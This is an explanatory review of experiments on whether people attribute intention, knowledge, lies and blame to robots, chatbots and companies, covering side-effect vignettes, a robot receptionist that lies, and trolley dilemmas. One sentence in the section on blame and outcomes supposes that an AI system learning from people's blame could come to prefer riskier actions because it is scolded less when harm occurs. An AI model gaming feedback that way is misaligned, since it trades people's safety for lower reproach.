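Esposito, Rossi and Rossi report that people often explain robots' mistakes as deliberate choices, but say that nobody yet knows whether this depends on how human the robot looks. They predict that a humanoid appearance will make people see more purpose, while a mechanical one will lead them to explain a mistake by the robot's design or as an accident. This fits only loosely with the results for the three agents, where a humanoid shape was apparently not enough to produce a clear gap between good and bad side effects. The two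 claims are compatible if a humanoid shape makes mistakes look somewhat more deliberate without producing that gap.

People's judgments may depend on what they learn about a robot as well as on its shape. According to *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, emotional information can make a robot seem more intentional, both in people's explicit ratings and in the brain's early processing of the face. The experiment didn't involve side effects, but it suggests that hearing about a robot's bad deed could change how purposeful the robot seems.

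### Companies have no faces

Companies are a useful comparison because people talk about them as agents even though they don't look like people. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, replaced the chairman with a board, which replies, "We don't care at all about harming the environment." They asked 65 people to rate from 0 to 8 how much they agreed that the board had intentionally harmed or helped the environment. The mean rating was 7.48 for harm and 1.29 for help.

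Knobe asked about blame or praise in the same questionnaire as intention, and the German survey put the blame question first, so thinking about blame could have influenced the answers about intention. Michael and Szigeti avoided this by asking separate groups about intention and about blame or praise. The gap in intention was still very large among people who weren't asked about blame. The 75 people asked about blame or praise gave the board 7.23 out of 8 for blame in the harm version and 3.45 for praise in the help version.

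The participants may have been thinking of the individual directors rather than the company. Michael and Szigeti therefore gave 102 new participants a version in which every member of the board personally opposed the program and tried to stop it, but the board adopted it anyway because the interests of the company and its shareholders prevailed. They also removed the quotation, in case "we" made people think of several individuals. People were apparently still willing to say that the board had intentionally done something none of its members wanted. The means were 6.94 for harm and 3.81 for help, and 76% judged the harm intentional, compared with 23% for the help.

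The gap was only about half as large as before, and nearly all of the change came from the help version. Removing the quotation had also removed the board's statement that it didn't care. On Pettit and Knobe's explanation, readers who aren't told that the board is indifferent to a benefit have less reason to deny that it meant to bring the benefit about. This explanation fits the change well, but it is only a suggestion, because Michael and Szigeti altered several things at once and recruited new people.

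These results are evidence against the view that an agent must look human before people show the effect, but they don't show that human likeness is irrelevant to robots. A board consists of human beings who discuss, vote and understand what pollution does, and even the story with dissenting directors implies that somebody voted for the program. People also have long practice in holding companies to account. Neither is true of a household robot, and perhaps a human face helps people to treat it as something that can be expected to behave decently. Michael and Szigeti also caution that people may be mistaken when they attribute intentions to groups, and the same applies to robots.

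### Chatbots and other software

Chatbots would be a better test than companies because they have no human members and usually no body, yet use language much as people do. Few published tests of the side-effect effect, even from 2024 to 2026, put a chatbot or another software agent in the chairman's place. Researchers could easily write a vignette in which a chatbot recommends a profitable plan while stating that the plan will harm (or help) a river, and compare it with one in which a human adviser writes the same words.

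*The AI Double Standard* (2024) comes closest in design. Its participants read about a chatbot or a human who did something immoral or morally neutral, then rated the agent's negative moral agency, roughly its capacity to do wrong. The immoral act raised the mean rating from 2.63 to 4.53 for the chatbot and from 2.67 to 5.30 for the human. The interaction between the kind of agent and the kind of act was significant, which is direct evidence that the immoral act changed judgments of the human more than judgments of the chatbot. Still, the chatbot's increase was about 70% of the human's, even though the chatbot had no lifelike face.

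This result can't stand in for a side-effect experiment. The study compared an immoral act with a neutral one rather than a beneficial one, and it measured whether people thought the chatbot was capable of doing wrong, not whether they thought it intended a particular wrong. Participants also judged the immoral act itself, whereas the chairman's harm is a by-product of making money. Still, the result makes it unlikely that people's judgments of a chatbot are entirely independent of how bad its actions are.

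In other recent research on the side-effect effect, language models make the judgments. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which models rated intention in 80 moral scenarios on a scale from 0 to 10. Models that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, gave similar ratings to good and bad side effects. Finetuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular uses, increased the gap in every model tested. For comparison, the paper cites a study by Zucchelli and colleagues in which human participants' mean ratings were 7.62 for negative side effects and 4.47 for positive ones.

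These results are not direct evidence of how people judge a chatbot's side effects. They do matter to researchers who might fill that gap with simulated participants of the kind that *HumanStudy-Bench* evaluates. If a researcher asked language models whether a chatbot had polluted the river intentionally, the answer would depend partly on how the models had been finetuned, and the researcher would still need to ask people.

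## Whether people mean it when they say a robot knew, wanted or lied

A participant who agrees that a robot "knew" about a danger may mean it literally, may be using shorthand, or may just be going along with the story. If she blames the robot because of what it knew, it matters a good deal which of these she meant. Stuart and Kneer designed the fertilizer experiment partly to find out which one participants mean.

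### Four questions about Jarvis

Each version of the story mentions the pollution and then adds either "Jarvis knows this" or "Jarvis does not know this". In the versions where nobody falls ill, Jarvis does the same thing, and the only difference is that heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong Jarvis's action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how strongly they agreed that Jarvis "knew" he would pollute the groundwater and "wanted" to. The table gives partial eta squared for each detail of the story.

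| Rating | Human, company or robot | Knew or did not know | Harm or no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.001 | 0.189 | 0.018 |
| Blame | 0.038 | 0.219 | 0.002 |
| "Knew" | 0.009 | 0.574 | 0.002 |
| "Wanted" | 0.006 | 0.132 | 0.000 |

Of the four ratings, only blame depended significantly on who Jarvis was. Participants blamed the employee and the company about equally and the robot somewhat less.

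The "wanted" ratings are more informative about how people reason than the "knew" ratings, because the story never mentions what Jarvis wants. People were more willing to say that Jarvis wanted the pollution when Jarvis had known about it. Even then, the average rating was below the midpoint of the scale for all three agents.

Participants gave the human employee low ratings for desire too, presumably because nobody in the story has a reason to want dirty water. The robot's low ratings therefore don't show that people won't credit robots with desires. Testing that would require asking whether the robot wanted something it was working towards, such as a bigger harvest, which Stuart and Kneer didn't do.

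The researchers checked whether robot enthusiasts were behind the results by asking participants how fascinating, worrying, likeable and overrated they found robots. These attitudes had no detectable relation to their ratings of Jarvis. Older participants blamed the robot a little less (a correlation of −0.20), but age had no comparable relation to the other ratings.

### "Knew" in quotation marks

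Stuart and Kneer then showed the story again and asked how far people agreed with four sentences, all on one screen: Jarvis *knew* he would pollute the groundwater, he "knew" it (in scare quotes), he *had information* that he would, and he *was aware* that he would. If people call a robot knowing only as a figure of speech, they should agree less with the plain word when a more fitting one is available. They should prefer the scare quotes or "had information" for the robot and plain "knew" for the employee.

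The wording had a small effect overall (partial eta squared 0.015), and the effect was not detectably different for the robot than for the humans (*p* = 0.39). Stuart and Kneer conclude that participants were unwilling to treat the robot's knowledge as only a metaphor.

This counts against the view that people find "knew" plainly wrong for a robot and will correct themselves when someone offers a better phrase. Several other explanations are still possible, because participants rated each sentence separately and never had to choose between them. A person who thinks that Jarvis really knew will also agree that he had information, since knowing something normally includes having information about it. A person who is speaking loosely may accept all four sentences.

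The scare quotes raise a further doubt. Writing that a human employee "knew" something suggests he didn't quite know it, so readers who notice the quotation marks should find that sentence odd. Yet the four sentences got similar ratings for the employee too, and ratings of knew and "knew" correlated at 0.967. The design explains part of this correlation, because half the participants had read that Jarvis didn't know and rated everything low. But many people also seem to have ignored the quotation marks, and if so, they can't have been refusing the metaphor.

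Participants had also rated the plain word "knew" on the previous screen, and anyone who wanted to seem consistent would have stuck to that answer. To disagree, they would have had to contradict the story, which includes the words "Jarvis knows this". A better test would describe only what the robot's sensors recorded and what it then did, and make people choose between "it really knew" and "it only acted as if it knew".

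### A hotel receptionist that lies

Saying that a robot lied attributes more to it than saying that it knew something. Linda Coleman and Paul Kay found in 1981 that people think of a typical lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes with the intention to deceive. The speaker's belief mattered most, and whether the statement was actually false mattered least. So anyone who says that a robot lied, and means it in the ordinary sense, is probably attributing a belief and an intention to it.

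In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) wrote a story about Ken, who staffs the reception desk of a London hotel. Ken is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, but tells the guest that the manager is not in the hotel. In one version, the manager is in her office. In the other, she has gone out on an errand without Ken knowing, so what he said happens to be true.

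Among the 333 participants who passed the checks, those who read that the statement was false were as likely to say that the robot had lied as that the human had (92% for each). When the statement happened to be true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a gap that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.125). Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human in both versions.

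A sentence described Jarvis's knowledge, but nothing in this story states that Ken intends to deceive anyone. Participants had to infer the intention, and at least about three in four did so in every version. This result is therefore better evidence that people attribute states of mind to a robot of their own accord than the "knew" ratings are.

There is one exception to the findings that Kneer calls "loud and clear". When the statement was accidentally true, people ascribed an intention to deceive more often to the human than to the robot (about 97% versus 78%, calculated from Kneer's regression figures). The difference between the agents depended significantly on whether the statement was true (*p* = 0.006). One possible reason is that the deceiver's purpose seems obvious when the guest has actually been misled. When the guest hasn't been misled, people can judge only by what they think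 is in Ken's mind, and they may be a little less sure of that when Ken is a robot.

Participants could answer only yes or no, like the people Knobe asked about the chairman. Anyone who thought the hotel had programmed its robot to say something false had no way to express that.

Psychologists at the University of Washington staged a lie in which a real robot, Robovie, gave students a false count of the items they had found in a scavenger hunt, according to Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm*. Many of the students became visibly upset and argued with it. Most held it morally accountable, less than they would a human but more than they would a vending machine. The University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) likewise refers to a "moderate amount" of morality.

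Students who got angry were clearly doing more than politely filling in a form. But people also get angry at printers, so anger alone doesn't show that the students thought Robovie had meant to cheat them. The students also placed the robot somewhere between a person and a machine, which is better evidence because it suggests they had considered what kind of thing it was.

### What a robot must understand before people say it knew

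If "knew" were only shorthand, people should use it as readily for simple machines, such as a thermostat that "knows" the room is cold, as for complex ones. Kneer and Stuart tested something close to this in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021) by giving 347 people a similar fertilizer story with three versions of the robot.

The simplest Jarvis has concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but not "pollution" or "human health". The middle version has those concepts too, can converse, and forms hypotheses about what people are thinking, which psychologists call theory of mind. The most advanced version also has something like emotions. For instance, it learns "distress" by associating the word with a low battery or an overheated motor. All three are aware of a 20% probability that the fertilizer will pollute the groundwater, and use it anyway.

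Kneer and Stuart asked participants whether Jarvis knew that the fertilizer would put people's health at risk, and treated the answers as a measure of recklessness. The robot's sophistication had a very large effect on the answers (partial eta squared 0.347) and a fairly large effect on blame (0.131). Both effects came entirely from the difference between the simplest robot and the other two. Quasi-emotions had no detectable further effect. Participants considered the action about equally wrong whichever robot did it.

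People deny that the simple robot knew about the health risk, even though they have read that it was aware of possible pollution. This suggests that they don't simply repeat what they have read or say that every machine in a story "knew" something. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that "knew" is a loose figure of speech, which would fit the simple robot just as well.

Kneer and Stuart go further and name theory of mind as the threshold for blame. Their design can't show that, because the middle robot gained the concepts, the ability to converse and theory of mind all at once. The concepts might be enough. A robot that has no concept of human health can't know that it is putting anyone's health at risk, whatever else it can do. Testing a robot that has the concept of health but no theory of mind would settle whether theory of mind is needed.

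### Less blame when people fell ill

Participants in the fertilizer study blamed the robot *less* when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer, who had not expected this result, call it the inverse outcome effect. People usually blame someone more when things turn out worse, and these participants did so with the employee and the company, at least when Jarvis hadn't known about the pollution.

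The drop in the robot's blame was barely significant when it had known (*p* = 0.047) and narrowly missed significance when it hadn't (*p* = 0.078). Only about 45 people read each version with the robot. Combining the two results gives stronger evidence (*p* of roughly 0.008), but nobody had predicted the effect, and a study with four ratings and twelve versions is likely to produce some surprising pattern by chance.

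The evidence is stronger that outcomes affected blame differently for the three agents (*p* < 0.001). But that difference could arise largely because people blamed the humans more for harm. The striking claim that harm lowers the blame a robot gets depends on the two weaker comparisons.

Stuart and Kneer suggest that when someone has been hurt, people want a human to answer for it, so they play down what the robot knew and deserved, and that they have no reason to do so when nobody has been hurt. Consistent with this, participants who read that Jarvis knew gave the robot lower knowledge ratings than the employee if people fell ill (*p* = 0.027) but not if nobody did (*p* = 0.910). However, the direct test of whether outcome affected knowledge ratings differently across the agents was not significant (*p* = 0.102), and nobody asked participants whether they were looking for a human to blame.

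Doing harm might also make a robot seem more mindless, but that wouldn't explain why only the robot's blame fell. Aleksandra Swiderska and Dennis Küster, whom Stuart and Kneer cite, found that people see less mind in a malevolent robot than in a kind one, and found the same for humans.

No one appears to have published a direct replication. The experiment on sophistication comes closest, since it also varied whether anyone fell ill and had nearly twice as many people judging a robot. It found no effect of the outcome on how much people blamed the robot (*p* = 0.418). The robot in that experiment knew only of a 20% risk, so the result isn't quite a failure to replicate, but one might expect a real effect to show up at least weakly.

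Other results show the opposite. Participants blamed the robot receptionist more when its statement was false than when it was accidentally true, as they did with the human. Stuart and Kneer also report Joo-Wha Hong's study of car accidents, in which people blamed an AI driver more than a human one, and the gap grew with the amount of harm. The inverse outcome effect may therefore be specific to the potato story or due to chance. If the effect is real, an AI system that learned from people's spoken blame could learn to prefer actions with a higher risk of harm, because people would scold it less when the harm occurred.

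### How people explain what a robot did

Researchers can see which words people choose by asking them to explain a robot's behaviour instead of giving them a rating scale. If a robot leaves a box behind, one person may refer to a mental state, saying that the robot thought the box was empty, while another may say only that its camera failed.

In a 2019 study described by Stuart and Kneer, Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle showed people a human or a robot behaving in equally surprising, intentional and desirable ways. People spontaneously explained the robot's behaviour with the same kinds of reasons as the human's, including beliefs and desires, but they mentioned needs and wants less often for robots. De Graaf and Malle concluded that people were comfortable treating robots as rational and as having knowledge.

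That last difference suggests that people say a robot "knew" something more readily than they say it "wanted" something, which the fertilizer study could not show. A study of paintings made by AI also suggests this. Kneer reports that he and Elzė Mikalonytė found people willing to call such a painting art, but unwilling to say that the system had wanted to make a painting, had made one intentionally, or even believed that it was making one.

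People sometimes judge how hard a robot is trying. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) compared small humanoid robots that seemed to fail from lack of effort with ones that seemed to fail from lack of ability. People attributed significantly more agency and, to a lesser extent, more responsibility to the robots that seemed not to try. They still felt and behaved differently towards the robots than one would expect them to towards people.

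People's answers can also depend on how directly they are asked. Jaime Banks gave people standard tests of theory of mind, which measure whether someone takes a character's beliefs into account. People interpreted a robot much as they did a human when both gave the same cues, such as gaze and voice. When Banks asked outright whether the robot had a mind, about 60% said no. Some people evidently reason about a robot's beliefs but deny that it has a mind.

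### Belief, metaphor, slip or make-believe

Stuart and Kneer offer two versions of what they call the slippery slope hypothesis. Both start from people's habit of taking Dennett's intentional stance towards robots. On the moderate version, this habit quickly and automatically makes a robot seem morally responsible, though people might change their minds on reflection. On the strong version, it leads people to conclude consciously that the robot has mental states, and they will stand by that conclusion.

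Stuart and Kneer take the test with the four sentences to favour the strong version, because people did not retreat from "knew". But the second screen only showed people the same story with different phrasings to choose from, and gave them no prompt to think again. If the reaction is automatic, people would need a reason to reconsider it, such as a question about what knowing involves or an explanation of how the robot works. Even an explanation may not be enough. In a study by Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti that Stuart and Kneer cite, information about an AI system's algorithm raised people's ratings of its mind and of its blame.

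Some evidence does support an automatic reaction. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, recalls an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people described small moving geometrical shapes as having beliefs and desires. Presumably nobody believed, on reflection, that the shapes had any. Banks's 60% also fit this reading, if the theory-of-mind tests measured people's quick response and the direct question their considered one.

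Metaphor explains the triangles equally well, but it explains less well why people sometimes refuse to use mental words. If they were only speaking figuratively, they would have no obvious reason to avoid saying "it wanted to make a painting" about an AI artist, or "it knew" about the simple version of Jarvis.

Make-believe is harder to rule out, because a vignette invites it. The philosopher Uwe Peters sorts the possible attitudes behind such statements. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, is concerned mainly with people who call chatbots conscious, but says that much of the analysis applies to other human-like descriptions of AI. He distinguishes ten attitudes, from a company's strategic pretence to outright delusion. Four of the milder ones could easily affect a survey:

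- In *conformist affirmation*, people give the answer that seems expected, whether or not it is true.
- In *imaginative affirmation*, they treat the claim as true in imagination, as one does with a cartoon character.
- In *acceptance*, they use the claim as a premise for reasoning and action without judging it to be true. A scientist can use Newton's mechanics in this way.
- In an *in-between belief*, they sincerely say that they believe it, but other responses, such as their reaction times in an association test, point the other way.

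All four can lead to the same rating on a seven-point scale. Researchers could separate them by looking at what else people do with the claim. Someone who accepts it should draw conclusions from it, unlike someone who is only conforming. In the fertilizer study, participants who gave the robot higher "knew" ratings also blamed it more (a correlation of 0.57), so they may well have been basing the blame on what they thought it knew. But readers of a novel also blame a villain for what he knew, so the test would have to go beyond the story, for example by asking people to make a decision about a real machine.

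Datteri doubts that people can attribute a mental state to a robot without any commitment to that state being real. He argues that attributing a belief to a robot consists of holding certain beliefs about the robot, though people differ in which ones they hold. A realist thinks that the robot has mental states. A fictionalist thinks that it has them within a story. A reductionist thinks that something non-mental, such as data in the robot's memory, makes it true to say that the robot knows something. Datteri sets apart the instrumentalist, who simply decides to talk about mental states because it helps with prediction.

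The reductionist suggests that people may mean "knew" literally but not mean much by it, a possibility that the contrast between literal and metaphorical leaves out. Perhaps they require only that the robot had the information, could understand what it was about and could have acted on it. That would explain why they treated "knew" and "had information" alike, why they denied knowledge to a robot without the relevant concepts, and why someone might say that a robot knew but had no mind. This reading fits the results better than metaphor does, although no one seems to have tested it directly. It would also mean that participants needn't be making the mistake described in both slippery slope hypotheses. A robot can have knowledge in this thin sense, but the step from such knowledge to blame would be doubtful.

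The lying study is harder to explain this way, since an intention to deceive seems to require more than stored information. People may have an equally thin notion of intention, on which a robot intends whatever its behaviour is organized to bring about. Or they may regard robots as partial moral agents, like children and some people with mental disorders, a possibility Stuart and Kneer mention as an alternative to their own hypotheses.

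People may predict a robot's behaviour about equally well whether or not they think its mental states are real. Datteri quotes Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, who know of no evidence that such beliefs affect people's ability to predict behaviour. A chess player can expect a program to "want" her queen, and defend the queen, whether or not she thinks the wanting is real. Blame could well be different, because it seems odd to resent a program for wanting the queen if one thinks the wanting is a useful fiction. An experiment could test this by asking the same people how real they think a robot's knowledge is and how much they blame the robot.

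### How much mind people see in chatbots

Jarvis and Ken are fictional robots whose stories say they can make their own decisions. Surveys about real chatbots have less consistent results. A representative American survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, cited by Ladak and colleagues, found that 10% of people believed ChatGPT was sentient, meaning that it can have positive and negative experiences. Twice as many believed that at least some existing AI system was sentient. Yet Peters cites two surveys, published in 2024 and 2025, in which most participants attributed consciousness to ChatGPT.

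The wording could account for much of the gap. Consciousness, in the sense of having subjective experience, is a weaker claim than sentience, because one can see a white wall without enjoying or disliking it. The form of the answer also matters, since a researcher who counts every rating above "not at all" as a yes will find far more believers than one who directly asks people what they believe.

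In the ratings by Ladak and colleagues, people saw very little feeling in any AI system. Jennie, a robot puppy, scored highest of these systems on experience, with 17 out of 100, compared with 97 for an adult human. Replika scored slightly higher than ChatGPT on experience. Replika, ChatGPT and Wysa, a chatbot for mental health support, didn't differ significantly on agency.

People rated Replika and Wysa higher in moral agency than every animal in the study except the chimpanzee, and rated ChatGPT level with a cat. So they held companion and support chatbots more answerable than ChatGPT without crediting them with more ability to plan. Perceived agency was also less closely related to moral agency among AI systems than among people, animals and objects. This fits poorly with the idea that people blame machines simply because they see minds in them.

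These ratings appeared in the spring of 2025. Chatbots can now do much more on their own, so people may rate their agency higher. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that presenting a language model as a companion also changes which mental capacities people attribute to it.

Peters notes that studies of consciousness in AI have relied entirely on people's stated views, which may not match their other reactions. A user can sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it.

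## Which moral norms people apply to robots

People can judge what a robot should do before it acts, based only on what they think is permissible, required or forbidden in its situation. They can judge how much blame it deserves only after it acts, and that judgment also depends on its intentions and reasons. For example, most people would blame a driver less for running a red light if he had a bleeding passenger than if he was bored, though he would break the same rule in both cases. If people blame a robot and a human differently for the same choice, they may hold the two to different norms, or they may apply the same norm and excuse one more readily.

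Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) point out in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* that a robot that can follow rules can be subject to a norm, but blaming it for a decision implies that it could also weigh conflicting reasons and choose. Their participants seem to have made this distinction. When explaining whether an act was permissible, 4.6% objected that a robot is not a proper target of moral judgment, compared with 18.2% when explaining their blame ratings.

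### Four miners on a runaway train

Most of this research uses a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A repairman, or in other versions "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is inspecting the switches on a railway that carries miners. The repairman or robot sees four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall. Switching the train onto a side rail will slow it down and save the four, but it will kill a single miner who is working there and wearing a headset that shuts out the noise of a power tool.

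In the fullest version, participants first say whether switching the train is morally permissible. They then learn what the agent did and rate how much blame it deserves on a slider from 0 to 100. They also explain their answers in writing.

The psychologist Bertram Malle, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues published the first comparison of this kind in 2015, based on two online experiments with a total of 316 people. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, an early draft of a later chapter by Scheutz and Malle, gives the figures for the second experiment. Participants gave the human 60 points of blame for sacrificing the one miner and 12 for letting the four die, and they gave the robot 40 and 29. The human's action was judged morally wrong by 49% and his inaction by 15%, compared with 13% and 30% for the robot.

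Researchers often summarize the human-robot asymmetry by saying that people blame humans for acting and robots for doing nothing. That describes the answers about wrongness, but the robot too received more *blame* for acting than for refraining. What differed was the size of the gap:

human: 60 − 12 = 48

robot: 40 − 29 = 11

The asymmetry is the 37-point difference between these gaps. In these figures, it arose because people judged a robot less harshly than a human for killing the one and more harshly for letting the four die. Results from later experiments conflict on which of these matters more.

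### A mechanical robot and a humanoid one

Readers can picture a "state-of-the-art repair robot" in many ways. In 2016, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle, Scheutz and two colleagues, added drawings to the story. Each of the 633 participants saw a man, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI system that watched the track through cameras. The text was identical for the two robots.

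People blamed the human 20 points more for acting than for refraining, but blamed the mechanical robot 7 points less for acting. They judged the humanoid robot much like the human, blaming it 10 points more for acting. This pattern appeared only when people read a neutral description of switching the train "onto the side rail". When they read about directing the train "toward the single miner", the difference between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared.

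Malle and Scheutz call this the first demonstration that a robot's appearance affects people's moral judgments of it. But only the mechanical robot differed significantly from the human, and the direct comparison between the mechanical and humanoid robots was not significant (*p* = 0.11). Kegel and Ghanem's comparison of androids and humanoids has the same weakness.

A second experiment with 941 people failed to replicate the first. Participants blamed every agent more for acting, including the mechanical robot. A third, with 423 people, changed the act to opening a chute so that a heavy cart falls onto the track and slows the train. The first experiment's asymmetry for the mechanical robot reappeared, but only weakly (*p* = 0.08). A version without pictures also showed it, with a reported *p* of 0.031. That figure matches a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.06.

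Malle and Scheutz still took some confidence from the overall pattern, and they reported the failed experiment in full. The pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't support a simple rule that people judge a robot more like a human the more it looks like one, because the stationary AI looked least like a person and people still blamed it in the same pattern as they blamed humans. The researchers suspect that most people have no mental image of an "AI" and fall back on what would be right or wrong for anyone. This may be true, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

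In the first experiment, people also rated how trustworthy, reliable, intelligent and well liked the agent was. They gave more favourable ratings to agents who diverted the train, including the human, even though they blamed him more for diverting it. Apparently, a participant can think the repairman did something blameworthy and still prefer him as a colleague.

### Japan and the United States

Nearly all the early participants were American. Komatsu and colleagues expected culture to affect norms more than blame, because norms depend on local traditions, while people everywhere seem able to work out what someone intended and why. They also expected Japanese participants to be readier to accept a robot sacrificing someone than a human doing so. People in Japan tend to keep the same relationships for life, which may make it less acceptable for a person to sacrifice somebody, but a robot has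 no such relationships.

Their first experiment used the railway story with Japanese internet users and analysed the answers of 503. Of these, 65% said that the robot could permissibly switch the train and 55% said that the human could. In the American study of 2015, the figures were 74% and 65%. The American gap is about as wide, but it wasn't significant because the study had only 127 people.

The second experiment ran in both countries at once, with 811 Japanese students and 518 American online workers. The agent had to open a chute that would drop a worker to his death on the tracks. Americans were about equally likely to permit this for the robot (55%) and the human (57%). Japanese participants permitted it more often for the robot (51%) than for the human (40%), and the difference between the countries was just significant (*p* = 0.04). Kneer and Viehoff call it a "value fork" when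 people want different values from machines than from humans.

The asymmetry in blame did not differ detectably between the countries, and Komatsu and colleagues treat it as a shared psychological process. The American results support this only weakly, because the extra blame for a robot that did nothing was not significant among Americans alone (*d* = 0.24, against 0.42 among Japanese participants).

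The table shows the mean blame in the experiments described so far, except the failed replication. The robot in the 2016 picture versions is the mechanical one.

| Experiment | Human acts | Human refrains | Robot acts | Robot refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, second experiment | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |
| Malle and Scheutz, first experiment | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
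| Malle and Scheutz, third, with picture | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, both countries | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In the 2016 experiments, people blamed the robot much less than the human for acting and only slightly more for refraining. In the experiments by Komatsu and colleagues, they blamed the robot about as much as the human for acting and clearly more for refraining. The claim that people blame robots for doing nothing therefore fits the last two rows much better than the three from 2016.

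### People who refuse to blame a robot

Part of the reason may be how researchers treat participants who reject the question. In their written explanations, some participants say that a robot has no conscience or only follows its program, or they blame its designers. In the 2016 experiments, between 23% and 36% of participants rejected artificial agents as targets of blame, and many of them set the blame slider to zero.

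Malle and Scheutz kept these people in their main analysis, which lowers the robot's average ratings and can also make an asymmetry appear where there is none. If a third of participants give the robot zero blame whatever it does, the gap between its average blame for acting and for refraining shrinks by a third, even if everyone else judges it exactly like a human. When Malle and Scheutz repeated the analysis without these participants, the asymmetry in the first experiment stayed about the same, so they can't fully explain it.

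Komatsu and colleagues left such people out from the start, which creates a different problem. The exclusions affected only the groups who read about a robot, because the objection that it is only a machine doesn't apply to a human repairman. The robot groups were therefore limited to people willing to blame robots, while the human groups still included people who weren't. In the two-country experiment, the researchers removed 151 of the 703 people who had read about the robot. If all 151 had given it zero blame and were spread evenly between the versions, its mean blame would have been about 33 for acting and 19 for refraining, compared with 41 and 14 for the human. The asymmetry would remain, but much of it would come from people blaming the robot less than the human for acting.

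Culture also affects these refusals. In the first experiment, 16% of the Japanese participants rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment, compared with 32% in the earlier American studies. When the researchers tested both countries together, the gap was smaller (19% and 25%).

### How well the asymmetry replicates

Komatsu and colleagues report an average effect of *d* = 0.25 across a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans. By the usual labels this is small, and small effects need large samples. For an experiment with four equal groups, the expected test statistic is roughly *d* × √*N* / 2, and it has to reach about 1.96 for significance. With 200 participants:

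0.25 × √200 / 2 = 1.77

Even if the effect is real and of exactly average size, an experiment this small will miss it more often than not. An experiment needs about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2015 study in *How Humans Judge Machines*, using the same questions and 200 participants. They found a slight, non-significant difference in the same direction, which is close to what one should expect from a small but real effect. The effect was stronger when the person on the track was a relative of whoever pulled the lever. The failed 2016 experiment had more participants overall, but only about 240 of them read the neutral wording with a human or a mechanical robot.

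Small changes to the story also affect blame. In their draft, Scheutz and Malle gave 199 people a version in which hitting the single miner slows the train. His death is a means of saving the others, whereas in the original it was closer to a side effect. Participants blamed both agents more for acting (42) than for refraining (22), with no detectable difference between human and robot. The new version also emphasized the lives saved more, so the researchers couldn't tell which change was responsible, and their sample was small for detecting any difference.

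Participants then judged the other kind of agent in the same situation. Of those who judged the human first, 14% thought it wrong of him to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot. Scheutz and Malle speculate that after reading about a machine that did not intervene, people expected a human to do better. Whatever the reason, people's opinions about the dilemma were not fixed, since they changed with the order of the questions.

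Outside sacrificial dilemmas, the difference in how people judge humans and machines sometimes disappears. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human or machine either followed or broke a norm. Participants assigned more blame when the norm was broken, and did so to a similar degree for humans and machines. These stories differ from the mine dilemma, where every choice breaks some norm and people have to decide which breach to forgive.

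In end-of-life care, as in the mine, whether people judge a machine differently from a human depends on what it chooses. Participants approved less of withdrawing life support when the doctor was an AI than when the doctor was human. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support or actively ended the patient's life, for example by lethal injection. A general dislike of machines making medical decisions would not produce that pattern.

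### A missile strike

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) moved the dilemma to a military setting. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent must decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching risks the life of a child, and cancelling the strike risks a terrorist attack.

In these three surveys, 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, but only 51% about the autonomous drone. Among the comfortable participants, more than 80% said the agent should launch, whether it was a person or a machine. They still blamed humans and machines differently, depending on whether the agent launched or cancelled.

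Malle and colleagues connect the difference to the pilot's place in a social structure. A pilot has superiors and orders, which people can cite to justify what he did. They less readily see an artificial agent as part of a chain of command, even one in the same air force. This is a reasonable interpretation of participants' explanations, but the comparison covers only about half of those asked about the drone. The other half might have applied different norms to it, or none.

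### Injury, unfairness and a flag

Trolley problems are a narrow test because somebody dies in every version. Hidalgo and colleagues wrote dozens of other scenarios and gave them to 5,904 people in the United States. Each person read about either a human or a machine. They classified the scenarios by five moral dimensions: harm, fairness, authority, loyalty and purity.

When someone was physically hurt, participants tended to judge a machine's action as more harmful and more immoral than the same action by a human. But they tended to judge a human more harshly than a machine for unfairness. In stories about hiring, university admissions and promotion, for example, they condemned the human more for a biased decision and also gave the human more credit for correcting one.

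Differences in perceived intention explained most of the gap between how people judged humans and machines for unfairness. A manager who passes over qualified women seems to mean it, while a program that does so may seem only to be repeating a pattern. Intention did not explain why people judged machines more harshly for physical harm.

"Explained" here refers only to a statistical relationship. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an agent, but they did not control how much intention participants saw in it. As with Knobe's chairman, participants may have seen more intention in the biased manager because they already condemned him.

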